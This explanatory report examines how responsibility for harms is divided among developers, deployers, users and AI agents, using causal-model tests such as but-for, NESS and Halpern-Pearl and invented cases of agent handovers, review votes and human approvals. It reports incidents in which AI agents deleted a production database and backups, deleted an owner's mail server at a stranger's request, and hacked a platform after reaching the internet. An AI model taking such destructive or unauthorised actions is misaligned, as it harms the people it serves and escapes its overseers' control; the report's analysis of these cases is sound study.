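# Apportioning responsibility for harms in chains of humans and AI agents

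## What is being divided, among whom, and for what purpose

Apportioning responsibility means saying which parties answer for a harm and, if someone wants numbers, how much of it each one answers for. Courts make this kind of allocation when they split damages between two careless drivers. The problem gets harder as the number of contributors grows, and philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools toward a goal with limited human direction, are a new kind of contributor. They delete files, send messages and pass work to one another, but courts cannot fine them.

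In standard usage, a developer builds the model, a deployer uses it in a product or process, and a user gives it the task. A chain is the ordered set of people, organisations and AI agents whose acts or omissions led to a harm.

In an invented example, a company that keeps appointment books for dental clinics buys access to a developer's model and sets up two agents to tidy its databases. It gives both agents a password that opens the live records as well as the test copies. The first agent inspects a database and wrongly reports that it is an old test copy. The second agent relies on the report and drafts a command to delete the database. Company rules require a human to approve deletions. The employee on duty has approved about four hundred of these commands without encountering a bad one. The employee approves this one in a few seconds, and twelve clinics lose their appointments.

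Nearly everyone in the chain can fairly be called responsible in some sense. The records would still exist if any one of the broad password, the false report, the drafted command or the approval had been missing. Catching bad deletions was the employee's job. The clinics have a contract with the company, so their lawyers will write to the company. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat may care most about the model's tendency to report guesses as facts, which the developer is best placed to change.

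Real incidents have a similar structure. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Some social media users faulted PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," the founder, Jer Crane, replied, as Information Age reported. Crane faulted the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but not one ordered by a program. ITPro reports that Railway has since recovered the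 data and extended the delay to programs. This chain had only one agent and no human approver, but people still disagreed about where the fault lay.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week experiment with agents in live email and chat systems, ran into the same difficulty. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. The researchers list five parties that might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted control of the machine, and the model provider whose training left the agent open to this kind of escalation. They do not choose among the five, and they point out that psychology, philosophy and law each address a different question about blame.

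### Four senses of "responsible"

Apportioning responsibility is difficult partly because the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, in which "responsible" means something different nearly every time it appears. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety, was responsible for the loss of the ship, and was legally responsible for the deaths, but he maintained throughout that the winter storms were responsible. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints the story. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and keeps four senses: causal, role, legal and moral.

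Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A party has it if they were even a minor cause of the harm. (The next section defines what counts as a cause.) In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash, though she may be wholly blameless.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. A person can have role responsibility for a system without being at fault for what it does, because a system can behave in a way nobody expected even when everyone in a role does their job properly. The two are easy to confuse, and Porter and colleagues point out that UNESCO does so in its recommendation on AI ethics, which says that responsibility and liability should always be attributable to people according to their role in a system's life cycle.

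Legal responsibility means that the law can punish a party or make it pay. Often the party must have done something wrong. Liability for negligence, for instance, requires that the party owed a duty of care and harmed the claimant by breaching it. But an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself, and under strict liability a manufacturer pays for a defective product however careful it was. The manufacturer may not be at fault, but it did make the product, so Johnson's description of strict liability as applying even to a party with no causal connection to the event seems too strong in its case.

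Porter and colleagues distinguish two layers of moral responsibility. First, an outcome is attributable to a person who caused it, acted voluntarily and without duress (the control condition), and could reasonably have foreseen it (the knowledge condition). That person owes an explanation. Second, the person is blameworthy only if they also fell short of a duty or of a reasonable standard of care.

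In the dental example, the parties are responsible in different senses. The company is probably responsible in all four. The employee plainly has causal and role responsibility, but she knew little, and whether she deserves blame depends on what anyone could have noticed at the four-hundredth command. The agents helped cause the harm and had tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that they can have no legal or moral responsibility, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. Whether an agent can deserve blame is disputed, and is discussed later. The developer also helped cause the harm, but whether it is responsible in any other sense is an open question.

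Confusing the senses of responsibility can do real damage to the person nearest the harm. Porter and colleagues describe a "liability sink", a human who absorbs liability that others should share. Their example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the driver was negligent, but she was the only one sentenced, while Uber settled with the family out of court and prosecutors found it not criminally liable. The case is a little less one-sided than the label suggests, because settling is also a way to answer for a death, though it spared Uber a civil court's judgment on its part in the crash.

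### Causal models and counterfactuals

Most claims of responsibility depend on a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the employee had refused, the clinics would still have their records. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," by which he meant a difference from what would have happened without it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

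A causal model is a tool for working out such claims. It consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. With all three conditions met and the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1", leaves the other equations alone and solves again. The meat comes out rare. The knob is still at 3, because the change affects only what depends on the flame, not the flame's own causes.

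The grill also needs oxygen, but the modeller has assumed there is enough and left it out of the model. Much of the argument about incidents depends on which conditions are left out in this way. Two people could model the PocketOS deletion differently without either making a mistake. Someone who treats Railway's instant deletion as part of the background will find that the agent and its access made the difference, while someone who makes the deletion rule a variable will find that a 48-hour delay would also have saved the data.

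### Three test cases

The rest of this report uses three small cases, whose details don't change, because real chains have too many parts to show clearly where two accounts of responsibility disagree.

- Handover case: a deployer grants too much access, one agent passes on a false statement, a second agent deletes records; each step was necessary.
- Vote case: a harmful release needs two approvals from three reviewing agents, and all three approve.
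- Approval case: an agent proposes a harmful command and a human, after many routine approvals, approves it.

For the handover case, let A be 1 if the deployer grants too much access, F be 1 if the first agent passes on the false statement, and D be 1 if the second agent orders the deletion. The second agent acts on what it receives, so D = F. The loss L occurs only if the second agent orders the deletion and the access permits it, so L = A × D. In the actual case, all four variables are 1. Setting any one of A, F or D to 0 would prevent the loss, so the model gives no reason to rank one step above another.

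In the vote case, by contrast, no single approval made a difference. The release goes ahead if V₁ + V₂ + V₃ ≥ 2, and the actual sum is 3. Changing any one vote lowers the sum to 2, which is still enough. Yet the approvals together are the whole reason the release happened. This is overdetermination, in which a harm has more contributors than it needed. Andreas and Guenther (2022) discuss a smaller version, a neuron that fires if either of two others fires. Stopping it from firing requires silencing both inputs.

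In the approval case the equation is L = P × H, where P stands for the agent's proposal and H for the human's approval. Both were necessary, so formally this is the handover case with one step removed. The case is harder than the equation suggests because, after a long run of harmless proposals, the human may have stopped examining them, so that H simply copies P. A habitual approval is a sign-off given by routine, without examination that could change the result. A causal model can represent the copying, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies with the person who stopped examining proposals or with the organisation that asked for so many reviews.

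### Three uses of an allocation

People want allocations for at least three purposes: to compensate victims, to review incidents, and to design the roles of the humans who oversee agents.

Compensation requires a party that can pay. In the dental example, that is the company or its insurer, and probably not the employee, even if she was wrong to give her approval. An incident review should cover everything that could have gone differently, including things that were nobody's fault. A review of the PocketOS deletion should therefore include Railway's lack of a delay, even if Railway owes PocketOS nothing.

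The two can reach opposite results on the same facts. Pettit's *Responsibility incorporated* starts from the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The official inquiry found the ferry company infected with "the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault and imposed no fitting penalty on anyone. Pettit argues that the company as a body should carry full responsibility even where its members individually do not.

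Some reviewers try to keep the purposes separate by avoiding certain words. NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises its patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues object that nobody can learn how a harm came about without talking about causes. They are surely right, but the worry behind the advice is reasonable, because staff who expect a review to be used in a lawsuit will tell the reviewer less.

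People design an oversight role before any harm occurs, so they have to ask what they can fairly expect of the person who fills it. Porter and colleagues say the role should be clear, suit the context, not be unfeasibly demanding, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They consider it unfeasible, for example, to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. An approver who must examine every command while keeping a queue of hundreds moving has too much to do, and the two duties conflict. For the dental company, the useful finding might be that people should approve far fewer deletions and see more information about each, but that wouldn't help the clinics' lawyers.

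### Five criteria

The same five criteria apply to every account in the following sections. Choosing these five was a matter of judgment, and a reader who cares only about who deserves blame could drop some of them.

Apportioning responsibility should leave every victim with someone who answers for the harm. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when the machine that did the harm is not a moral agent and no human had enough knowledge or control to count as responsible. How common such gaps are is disputed. Some of the philosophers whom Porter and colleagues survey think they arise only when a system does something truly unforeseen, and that even then responsibility traces back to whoever took the risk of deploying it. In law, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. A Harvard group that Farrar (2026) describes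 in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* would treat AI systems as medieval English law treated animals. Most systems would be like dogs, whose owners answer for them even when they are dangerous. The hard category is the wolf, a high-risk system with no identifiable person to hold accountable. Farrar's nearest real example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked the platform Hugging Face, but those agents had an identifiable owner, which makes them closer to escaped dogs than to wolves.

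Shares of responsibility should not change merely because someone describes the same system differently. Porter and colleagues allow that one may treat a swarm of AI systems as many systems or as one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives an example in which eighteen agents, each with its own tasks and memory, might count as eighteen actors or as one. In the vote case, no party's approval made a difference if the three reviewers are three parties, but if they are copies of one model and count as one party, that party's approval was necessary. Whether the copies tend to make the same mistakes is a fact about the system, so it should be considered when assigning shares. The number of names the deployer has given them should not matter, because otherwise a deployer could dilute responsibility by adding agents.

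Shares should also depend on knowledge and control, for the same reasons that moral responsibility does. This conflicts with the demand that every victim have someone to turn to. Strict liability helps victims who would otherwise have no one, precisely because it applies regardless of what the payer knew. Ignoring knowledge may be acceptable for compensation, but it would be a poor way to decide whom to blame.

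An allocation of responsibility should give parties reason to take care before harm occurs. If the dental company can put the whole loss on its employee, it has little reason to change the password. Johnson notes that some philosophers see the whole practice of holding people responsible as a way to press them to behave well. *Agents of Chaos* summarises work by legal scholars who similarly expect developers to design safer products if they must pay for defective ones or hand over profits made unjustly at others' expense. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks this incentive would work but that the law does not yet provide it.

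Finally, someone has to be able to get the evidence. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard group, describes to Farrar a task that an agent spreads over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who did what. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the difficulty depends partly on logging, which a deployer can improve, and partly on behaviour that appears only when agents interact, where there may be no single failure to find. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a chain of many agents may have no unique end at which responsibility stops. But investigators can test counterfactuals with software in a way they can't with human witnesses. If they have kept the model and its inputs, they can rerun a step with one thing changed, many times if the output varies.

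## When an act counts as a cause of the harm

### The but-for test

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs. In a causal model, the test consists of changing the variable for the act and checking whether the harm still occurs.

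In the handover case, everyone is a but-for cause because each of the three steps was necessary for the loss. The first agent counts even though it never touched the records, since the test includes effects that come about through someone else's act.

In the vote case, nobody is a but-for cause, because the release had one more approval than it needed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get the same result for an election won 11–0, and remark that people call the cause of such a win somewhat "diffuse". That may be a fair description of an electorate, but it is a poor one of three reviewers whose only job was to stop harmful releases. Relying on the but-for test would also reward bad design. When two reviewers must both approve a release, each approval is a but-for cause. If a third reviewer that approves everything is added and the threshold stays at two, none of the three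 approvals is a but-for cause.

In the approval case, where L = P × H, the proposal and the approval are both causes, even if the approval was habitual, because under the test the harm doesn't happen if the human refuses. But the human's fault, if any, was approving without looking, and that may not have caused the harm. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that the law requires a link between the injury and the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct, not the conduct as a whole. Suppose the approval screen in the dental example showed only the name of the database and the agents' assurance that it was an old test copy. A careful employee would have approved that too, so the employee's carelessness did not cause the loss, although her approval did.

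### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The American legal scholar Richard Wright named the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in 1985. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) quotes his definition of a cause as "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions", where the set was enough to produce the result. Wright was reviving an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 treatise on causation in the law, and the German law professor Ingeborg Puppe had independently reached much the same test in 1980.

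To test whether an act was a cause of a harm, one lists conditions that actually held and that together were enough for the harm. Then one removes the act from the list and checks whether the remaining conditions would still have been enough. The act was a cause if there is at least one such list for which they would not have been.

In the vote case, the list "reviewer 1 approves, reviewer 2 approves" contains two approvals, which are enough. Without reviewer 1's approval, only one is left, which is not enough. Reviewer 1's approval was therefore a cause, and a suitable pairing gives the same result for each of the others. Wright and Puppe work through this example, with three votes cast where two would be enough. They also answer the objection that leaving reviewer 3 off the list amounts to pretending that reviewer 3 never approved. The third approval is still a fact, but this list doesn't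 need it.

Wright and Puppe disagree about a case that matters for panels of AI agents. One voter casts two votes, another casts one, and two votes are enough. The voter with two votes is plainly a cause. Wright thinks the other voter is too, because if the larger contribution is described as "at least one vote", the single vote is needed to complete the set. Puppe rejects that description, so she doesn't count the single vote as a cause. Now suppose that two of three reviewing agents are copies of one model, and an investigator counts them as one party with two votes. On Puppe's view, the third reviewer stops being a cause merely because the investigator counted differently, while on Wright's view it remains one. If allocations of responsibility shouldn't depend on how someone describes the system, this favors Wright's view, though his reading stretches the word "necessary".

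The result also depends on how "sufficient" is defined. For causal models, *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines a set of conditions as sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. Under this definition, the first agent in the handover case no longer counts as a cause of the loss. Broad access and the deletion order guarantee the loss by themselves, but broad access and the false statement don't, because D, the deletion order, could still be 0. The remedy is to apply the test to each link in the chain separately. The false statement was a NESS cause of the deletion order, and the deletion order was a NESS cause of the loss.

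But tracing causes link by link can mislead. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, retells Ned Hall's story of Billy, who has a mild illness. Monday's doctor gives him a dose of medicine, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. One dose is harmless and two are lethal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold off, and holding off kept Billy alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep Billy alive, because he would have lived without it. An investigator who traces a long chain of agents back one handover at a time can make the same mistake. Beckers instead recommends a "counterfactual NESS" test, which adds a comparison with what would have followed from a different act.

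### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed the investigator to apply it in altered circumstances. Reviewer 1's approval made no difference in the actual case, but it would have if reviewer 3 had refused. It is hard to say which alterations are fair, and with enough of them almost any act would make a difference to almost any outcome.

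Their original definition has three conditions, one of them in two parts. An act is a cause of a harm if:

- AC1: the act and the harm both happened.
- AC2(a): there is a set of other variables, W, and a choice of values for them, such that with W at those values and a different act, the harm would not have happened.
- AC2(b): with W at those same values and the act as it really was, the harm still happens, even if any of the variables outside W go back to their actual values.
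- AC3: nothing in the cause is superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the conditions above.

AC2(a) applies the but-for test in altered circumstances. AC2(b) ensures that the alterations don't themselves cause the outcome. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

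Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 because of a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of death because the loading would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 version requires the harm to follow even if only some of the variables in W take their altered values. With C's shot removed and B still not shooting, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause. A deployer would be in A's position if it issued a broad password that no agent ever used and an agent then deleted the records by another route.

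Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler. The investigator may hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values, and so can't suppose that reviewer 3 refused. AC2(b) then holds automatically, so the definition no longer includes it.

The two definitions identify different causes in the vote case. Under the original definition, we can put reviewer 3's vote in W and set it to 0. The release then goes ahead if reviewer 1 approves, making two approvals, but not if reviewer 1 refuses, leaving one. So reviewer 1's approval is a cause by itself, and by symmetry so is each of the others. Under the 2015 definition, the votes of reviewers 2 and 3 can only be held at 1, so changing reviewer 1's vote alone makes no difference. Changing any two votes does prevent the release, because only one approval is left. AC3 rules out the set of all three, since changing two is already enough. The causes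 are therefore the three pairs of approvals, and each reviewer's approval is only part of a cause.

Halpern sees merit in both results. It seems natural to call each approval a cause, but the 2015 definition distinguishes a harm that needed every contributor from one that would have happened with fewer, and the original does not. This distinction is useful in an incident review because it shows that fixing one reviewer would not have stopped this release. In a compensation case, it could be dangerous if a court took "only part of a cause" to mean "not a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the 2015 definition, and anyone who uses that definition to decide who answers for a harm should read it that way. The next section covers how much each reviewer answers for.

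The earlier versions are so permissive that they can count people as causes of a result they voted against. Halpern reports an example from Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for B are rightly not causes of A's victory. But they become causes if the ballot also includes a third candidate, even though nobody votes for that candidate. If eight of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate, A would have led by 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching as well. The same problem might arise in a review panel of agents that can "approve", "refuse" or "escalate". The 2015 version avoids it by holding the other votes as they were actually cast.

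The choice of version doesn't matter for the handover and approval cases, because Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions.

### A timer in the approval case

The but-for test does worst in cases of preemption. Suppose that in the approval case, the human can approve the command or leave it alone, and the system approves it automatically if she hasn't answered after ten minutes. She approves it within seconds.

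Let T be 1 if the timer approves the command. The timer approves it only if there is a proposal that the human has not approved, so T = P × (1 − H). The harm happens if there is a proposal and either the human or the timer approves it, so L = P × max(H, T). In the actual case, P and H are 1, so T is 0 and L is 1.

If we set H to 0 to run the but-for test on the human, T becomes 1 and L is still 1. The harm would have happened anyway, ten minutes later, so she is not a but-for cause. The timer isn't one either, since it never went off. That leaves only the agent's proposal as a but-for cause. Under this test, a company could keep any approver from counting as a cause by installing a timer on every approval screen, which can't be right.

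Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, her approval counts as a cause again. Even the strict 2015 version allows the investigator to hold T at 0, because that was its actual value. With T at 0 and H set to 0, L = 1 × max(0, 0) = 0. This reasoning follows an example of Hall's that recurs throughout the literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first, but Billy's would have smashed it otherwise. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Holding facts fixed in this way doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock smashes the bottle whether or not he throws. Similarly, the engineer who switched on the timer is not a cause of this harm under any version, because the timer did nothing, though an incident reviewer should still want it removed.

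The NESS test gives the same answer, but only under a strict meaning of "sufficient". A proposal and a running timer seem sufficient for the command to go through, since it does so whatever the human does. That would make switching on the timer a cause. Halpern raised this problem in 2008 with an example of Wright's, in which Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned and Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison acts. Wright says the poison was a cause only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoned tea guaranteed her death either way, so it still counts as sufficient in the obvious sense. He proposes that a set must stay sufficient when any other facts that were true at the time are added. Once we add the fact that the timer never went off, the proposal and the running timer no longer guarantee that the command goes through, while the proposal and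 the human's approval still do. Wright and Puppe make a similar point about a fire that arrives after a house has burned down, which lacks a house to burn. The timer likewise lacked the ten minutes of silence it needed to trigger the command.

Some lawyers try to save the but-for test by describing the harm more exactly. On this approach, the human is a but-for cause of the records vanishing at 10:02 rather than 10:12. Wright and Puppe reject this because investigators who can freely add details to the harm can make anything a cause, even the victim's hat, by including it in the description. Friedrich Toepel, who defends the but-for test, replies that the time of a death matters because shortening life is what makes killing a harm. That seems fair for deaths, but losing a database ten minutes earlier usually makes no difference.

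Holding the timer fixed has its own difficulty, though. Halpern discusses another of Hall's stories, in which an engineer at a railway switch sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and hardly anyone would say that she caused it to arrive. Yet if the model has one variable for "went left" and one for "went right", its equations have the same form as the timer's. If we hold "went left" at 0 and undo the flip of the switch, the train never arrives, so she counts as a cause. Halpern's answer is to exclude scenarios that are less normal than what really happened, such as a train not going left when the switch points left. But a timer that does nothing after ten minutes without an answer is abnormal in the same way, so this answer also rules out the human approver as a cause.

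The 2005 definition offers a way to separate the approver from the railway engineer, because it permits changes to what was actually the case. If the timer is switched off, the approver's decision settles the matter, and a system without automatic approval is normal. The matching change in the railway story is to block the left-hand track, which is not normal. So the 2005 definition, with abnormal scenarios ruled out, counts the approver as a cause but not the engineer. This doesn't settle which version of the definition is better, because if both tracks are blocked, the 2005 definition makes the engineer's flip a cause of the train's *failure* to arrive, and ruling out abnormal scenarios doesn't help. It does suggest that equations alone can't explain why the approver is a cause, and that the explanation also depends on some view of what normally happens or ought to happen.

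### Omissions, and which of them count

Many failures in a chain are omissions, such as a developer not testing the model or a monitoring system not looking at the command. None of the definitions requires a cause to be a positive act, so a variable can represent an omission. Let M be 1 if a monitor looks at the command and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a monitor that looks always blocks a harmful command. The approval case becomes L = P × H × (1 − M), where M is actually 0. Setting M to 1 makes L 0, so the failure to look was a but-for cause.

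Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* that an omission can contribute to a harm without exerting any force, usually by letting a preventive process fail. Some legal philosophers, including Michael Moore, deny that absences are causes. That position is hard to apply to incidents like the PocketOS deletion, where the lack of a delay on the cloud provider's side was plainly part of what went wrong.

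The developer's failure to test is harder to establish as a cause of the harm than the monitor's failure to look, because testing would have prevented the harm only through more steps. The tests would have had to reveal the fault, and the developer would have had to fix it or warn the deployer. If the tests would have missed the fault, then skipping them did not cause the harm, however careless it was.

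If omissions can be causes, a single harm can have far too many causes. Halpern imagines a hospital with a hundred doctors, where Doctor 1 is assigned to treat Billy and forgets. Any of the other ninety-nine could have treated him, so if the model has a variable for each doctor, all hundred failures to treat Billy are causes of his still being sick on Tuesday. The same problem arises in a company with one monitor assigned to deletions and ninety-nine other agents that can read the same log.

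Halpern's solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are, with 0 as the most normal:

- Rank 0: no doctor has the job of treating Billy and none treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor has the job and does it.
- Rank 2: one doctor has the job and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor has the job and a different doctor treats him.

An alternative can show that something was a cause only if the alternative is at least as normal as what actually happened, which has rank 2. Doctor 1 treating Billy has rank 1, which is more normal, so doctor 1's failure to treat him is a cause. Another doctor stepping in has rank 3, so the other ninety-nine doctors' failures are not causes. Likewise, in the company, the assigned monitor is a cause, but the agents that only had access to the log are not. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people asked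 to imagine that an event hadn't happened tend to change its exceptional features and keep its routine ones.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that it covers statistics, conventions and moral obligations, and that this makes the choice of what is normal harder to justify. The two meanings give opposite results when approval has become habitual. After four hundred approvals without a real look, a careful examination would have been unusual, so on the statistical reading the failure to examine is not a cause. It is a cause if "normal" means what the job requires. The statistical reading would also excuse every developer in an industry where nobody tests, so responsibility has to be allocated by what the job requires. Whether anybody could have done the job is a separate question.

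Wright and Puppe want "cause" to refer only to what contributed to the harm under the laws of nature, and would leave norms to a separate discussion of who should answer for it. All hundred doctors would then presumably be causes, and duty would rule out ninety-nine of them afterwards. For most purposes the result is the same. Their approach makes it clearer when a dispute is about someone's duties rather than about facts. But it also produces a list of causes too long for any incident reviewer to write out in full, so some view of who was supposed to do what will still affect which causes the reviewer lists.

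### The choice of variables

The most serious objection to this approach is that the verdict depends on which model someone chooses. The vote case shows this. Suppose the log records that reviewers 1, 2 and 3 approved in that order, and that the system released on the second approval. A modeler could add a variable C, which is 1 only if reviewer 3 approves and exactly one of the other two does, so that reviewer 3's approval completes the pair. The release then goes ahead if reviewers 1 and 2 both approve or if C is 1. This model gives the same result as the original for every combination of votes. But C was actually 0, because reviewers 1 and 2 both approved. If C is held at 0 and reviewer 1's vote is changed to 0, there is no release. Under the 2015 definition, reviewers 1 and 2 are now each a cause on their own, and reviewer 3 isn't part of any cause.

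Whether an act counts as a cause depends on the values each variable can take, as well as on which variables are included. In the timer example, the human could only approve or stay silent. If she also had a "reject" button that cancelled the command, she could have prevented the harm and would be a but-for cause. Halpern gives an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier definitions, whether the smaller polluter is a cause depends on whether the larger one *could* have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Similarly, in the example of the merged reviewers, the remaining reviewer is a cause only if the two copies of the model can disagree, which makes a joint vote of 1 possible. If they always vote alike, their joint vote can only be 0 or 2.

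Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, replies that when a simple model leads to an odd verdict, usually two different stories fit it, and adding a variable distinguishes them. This reply works well for the vote. The simple model is right if the system counted all three approvals together at the end. If it released on the second approval, the detailed model is right, and reviewer 3 approved a release that had already happened. An investigator can find out which by reading the log. The pollution and reviewer examples also depend on facts that someone could check, at least in principle.

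Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgments of cause are partly subjective. In their view, a causal model's equations are objective because they describe what would happen if someone intervened, but the choice of variables is subjective. After a serious car accident, a traffic engineer may point to the design of the road, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup, and all of them can be right. Halpern and Hitchcock still think the choice of model needs justification. For example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to be able to defend the model, and the other side has to know what would count as fair criticism of it. An open argument about the model is better than two experts simply disagreeing about "the root cause". But a deployer can still commission a report whose model has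 no variable for the access it gave an AI agent.

Halpern also shows that this instability can be limited. One can keep adding variables to a model, without disturbing the relations already in it, so that an act switches endlessly between cause and non-cause. Excluding abnormal scenarios prevents this, given a suitable ranking of how normal each scenario is. Adding a variable can then overturn a finding that someone was a cause, but not a finding that they weren't. However, this result concerns the 2005 definition. Under the 2015 version, extra detail can turn part of a cause into a full cause, as it did for reviewers 1 and 2.

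Chains of agents raise a further problem, because agents react to one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) illustrate this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with a story in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. An agent that deletes records only after another agent has backed them up would raise the same problem. Ruling out abnormal scenarios solves the coffee story, but Triantafyllou and colleagues construct others that it doesn't solve, and they propose a new definition with variables for the information each agent had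 when it acted. They compared definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In most games with 12 actions in total, the 2015 definition broke one of their two conditions for at least two actions, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting for such errors shifted the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method. These figures measure disagreement with the researchers' own conditions, so they show that the choice of definition matters a lot in sequences of this kind, but they don't show which definition is right.

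They also point out that when an agent's output varies from run to run, several causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different things about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose investigators rerun the second agent in the handover case a thousand times without the false statement, and it orders the deletion in fifty runs. The investigators have learned that the statement made a deletion much more likely, but not whether this deletion would have happened without it.

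## How large a share: counting changes and averaging contributions

To divide damages, a court needs to know how much each party contributed to a harm, as well as which parties caused it. A reviewer needs the same information to judge which repair would have done the most good. There are two main ways to calculate these contributions from a causal model. One is to count how many other things would have had to change before a party's act made the difference. The other is to imagine the parties joining one at a time and average what each adds.

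### Counting changes

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the party's act. A party whose act was not a cause gets 0. In their example of an election won 11–0, six votes are enough to win, so five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result. This makes k 5 and each voter's degree 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them gets 1. The five on the losing side get 0.

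In the handover case, the deployer and both agents each get 1, because each step was necessary. In the approval case, the agent and the human also each get 1, whether or not the human looked at the command. The next section covers a separate measure that accounts for what each party believed. In the vote case, reviewer 1's approval would have decided the outcome if one of the other two had refused. That is one change, and the same is true for the other reviewers, so each gets 1/2.

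The approval screen with a timer is less clear. If the investigator may suppose that the timer does nothing when the human doesn't answer, her approval has degree 1. If that supposition is too unreasonable, the timer must be switched off before her approval can make a difference, and her degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy's rock. A company therefore can't use a timer to reduce an approver's degree to 0, but it can argue that the timer halves it.

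These numbers don't sum to one. They total 3 for the parties in the handover case, 1½ for the reviewers, and 6 for the six voters who won 6–5. Each number measures how close a party came to deciding the outcome alone. Several parties can be close at once, so the numbers don't divide a total among them. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

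Read that way, the measure is useful to an incident reviewer because, like Halpern's 2015 definition, it shows how many repairs would have been needed. A degree of 1 means that one repair would have been enough, and a degree of 1/2 means that it would have taken two. Chockler and Halpern also apply the measure to fault tolerance, where a component has degree 1 if nothing else makes up for its failure.

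This measure is a poor guide to how much each person should pay. Suppose that Suzy and Billy smash a bottle worth $100. If their rocks hit together and one would have been enough, each has degree 1/2. If it took both rocks, each has degree 1, and charging each of them that share of the damage would give the owner $200 for a $100 bottle. The measure also ignores how many others were equally critical. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election.

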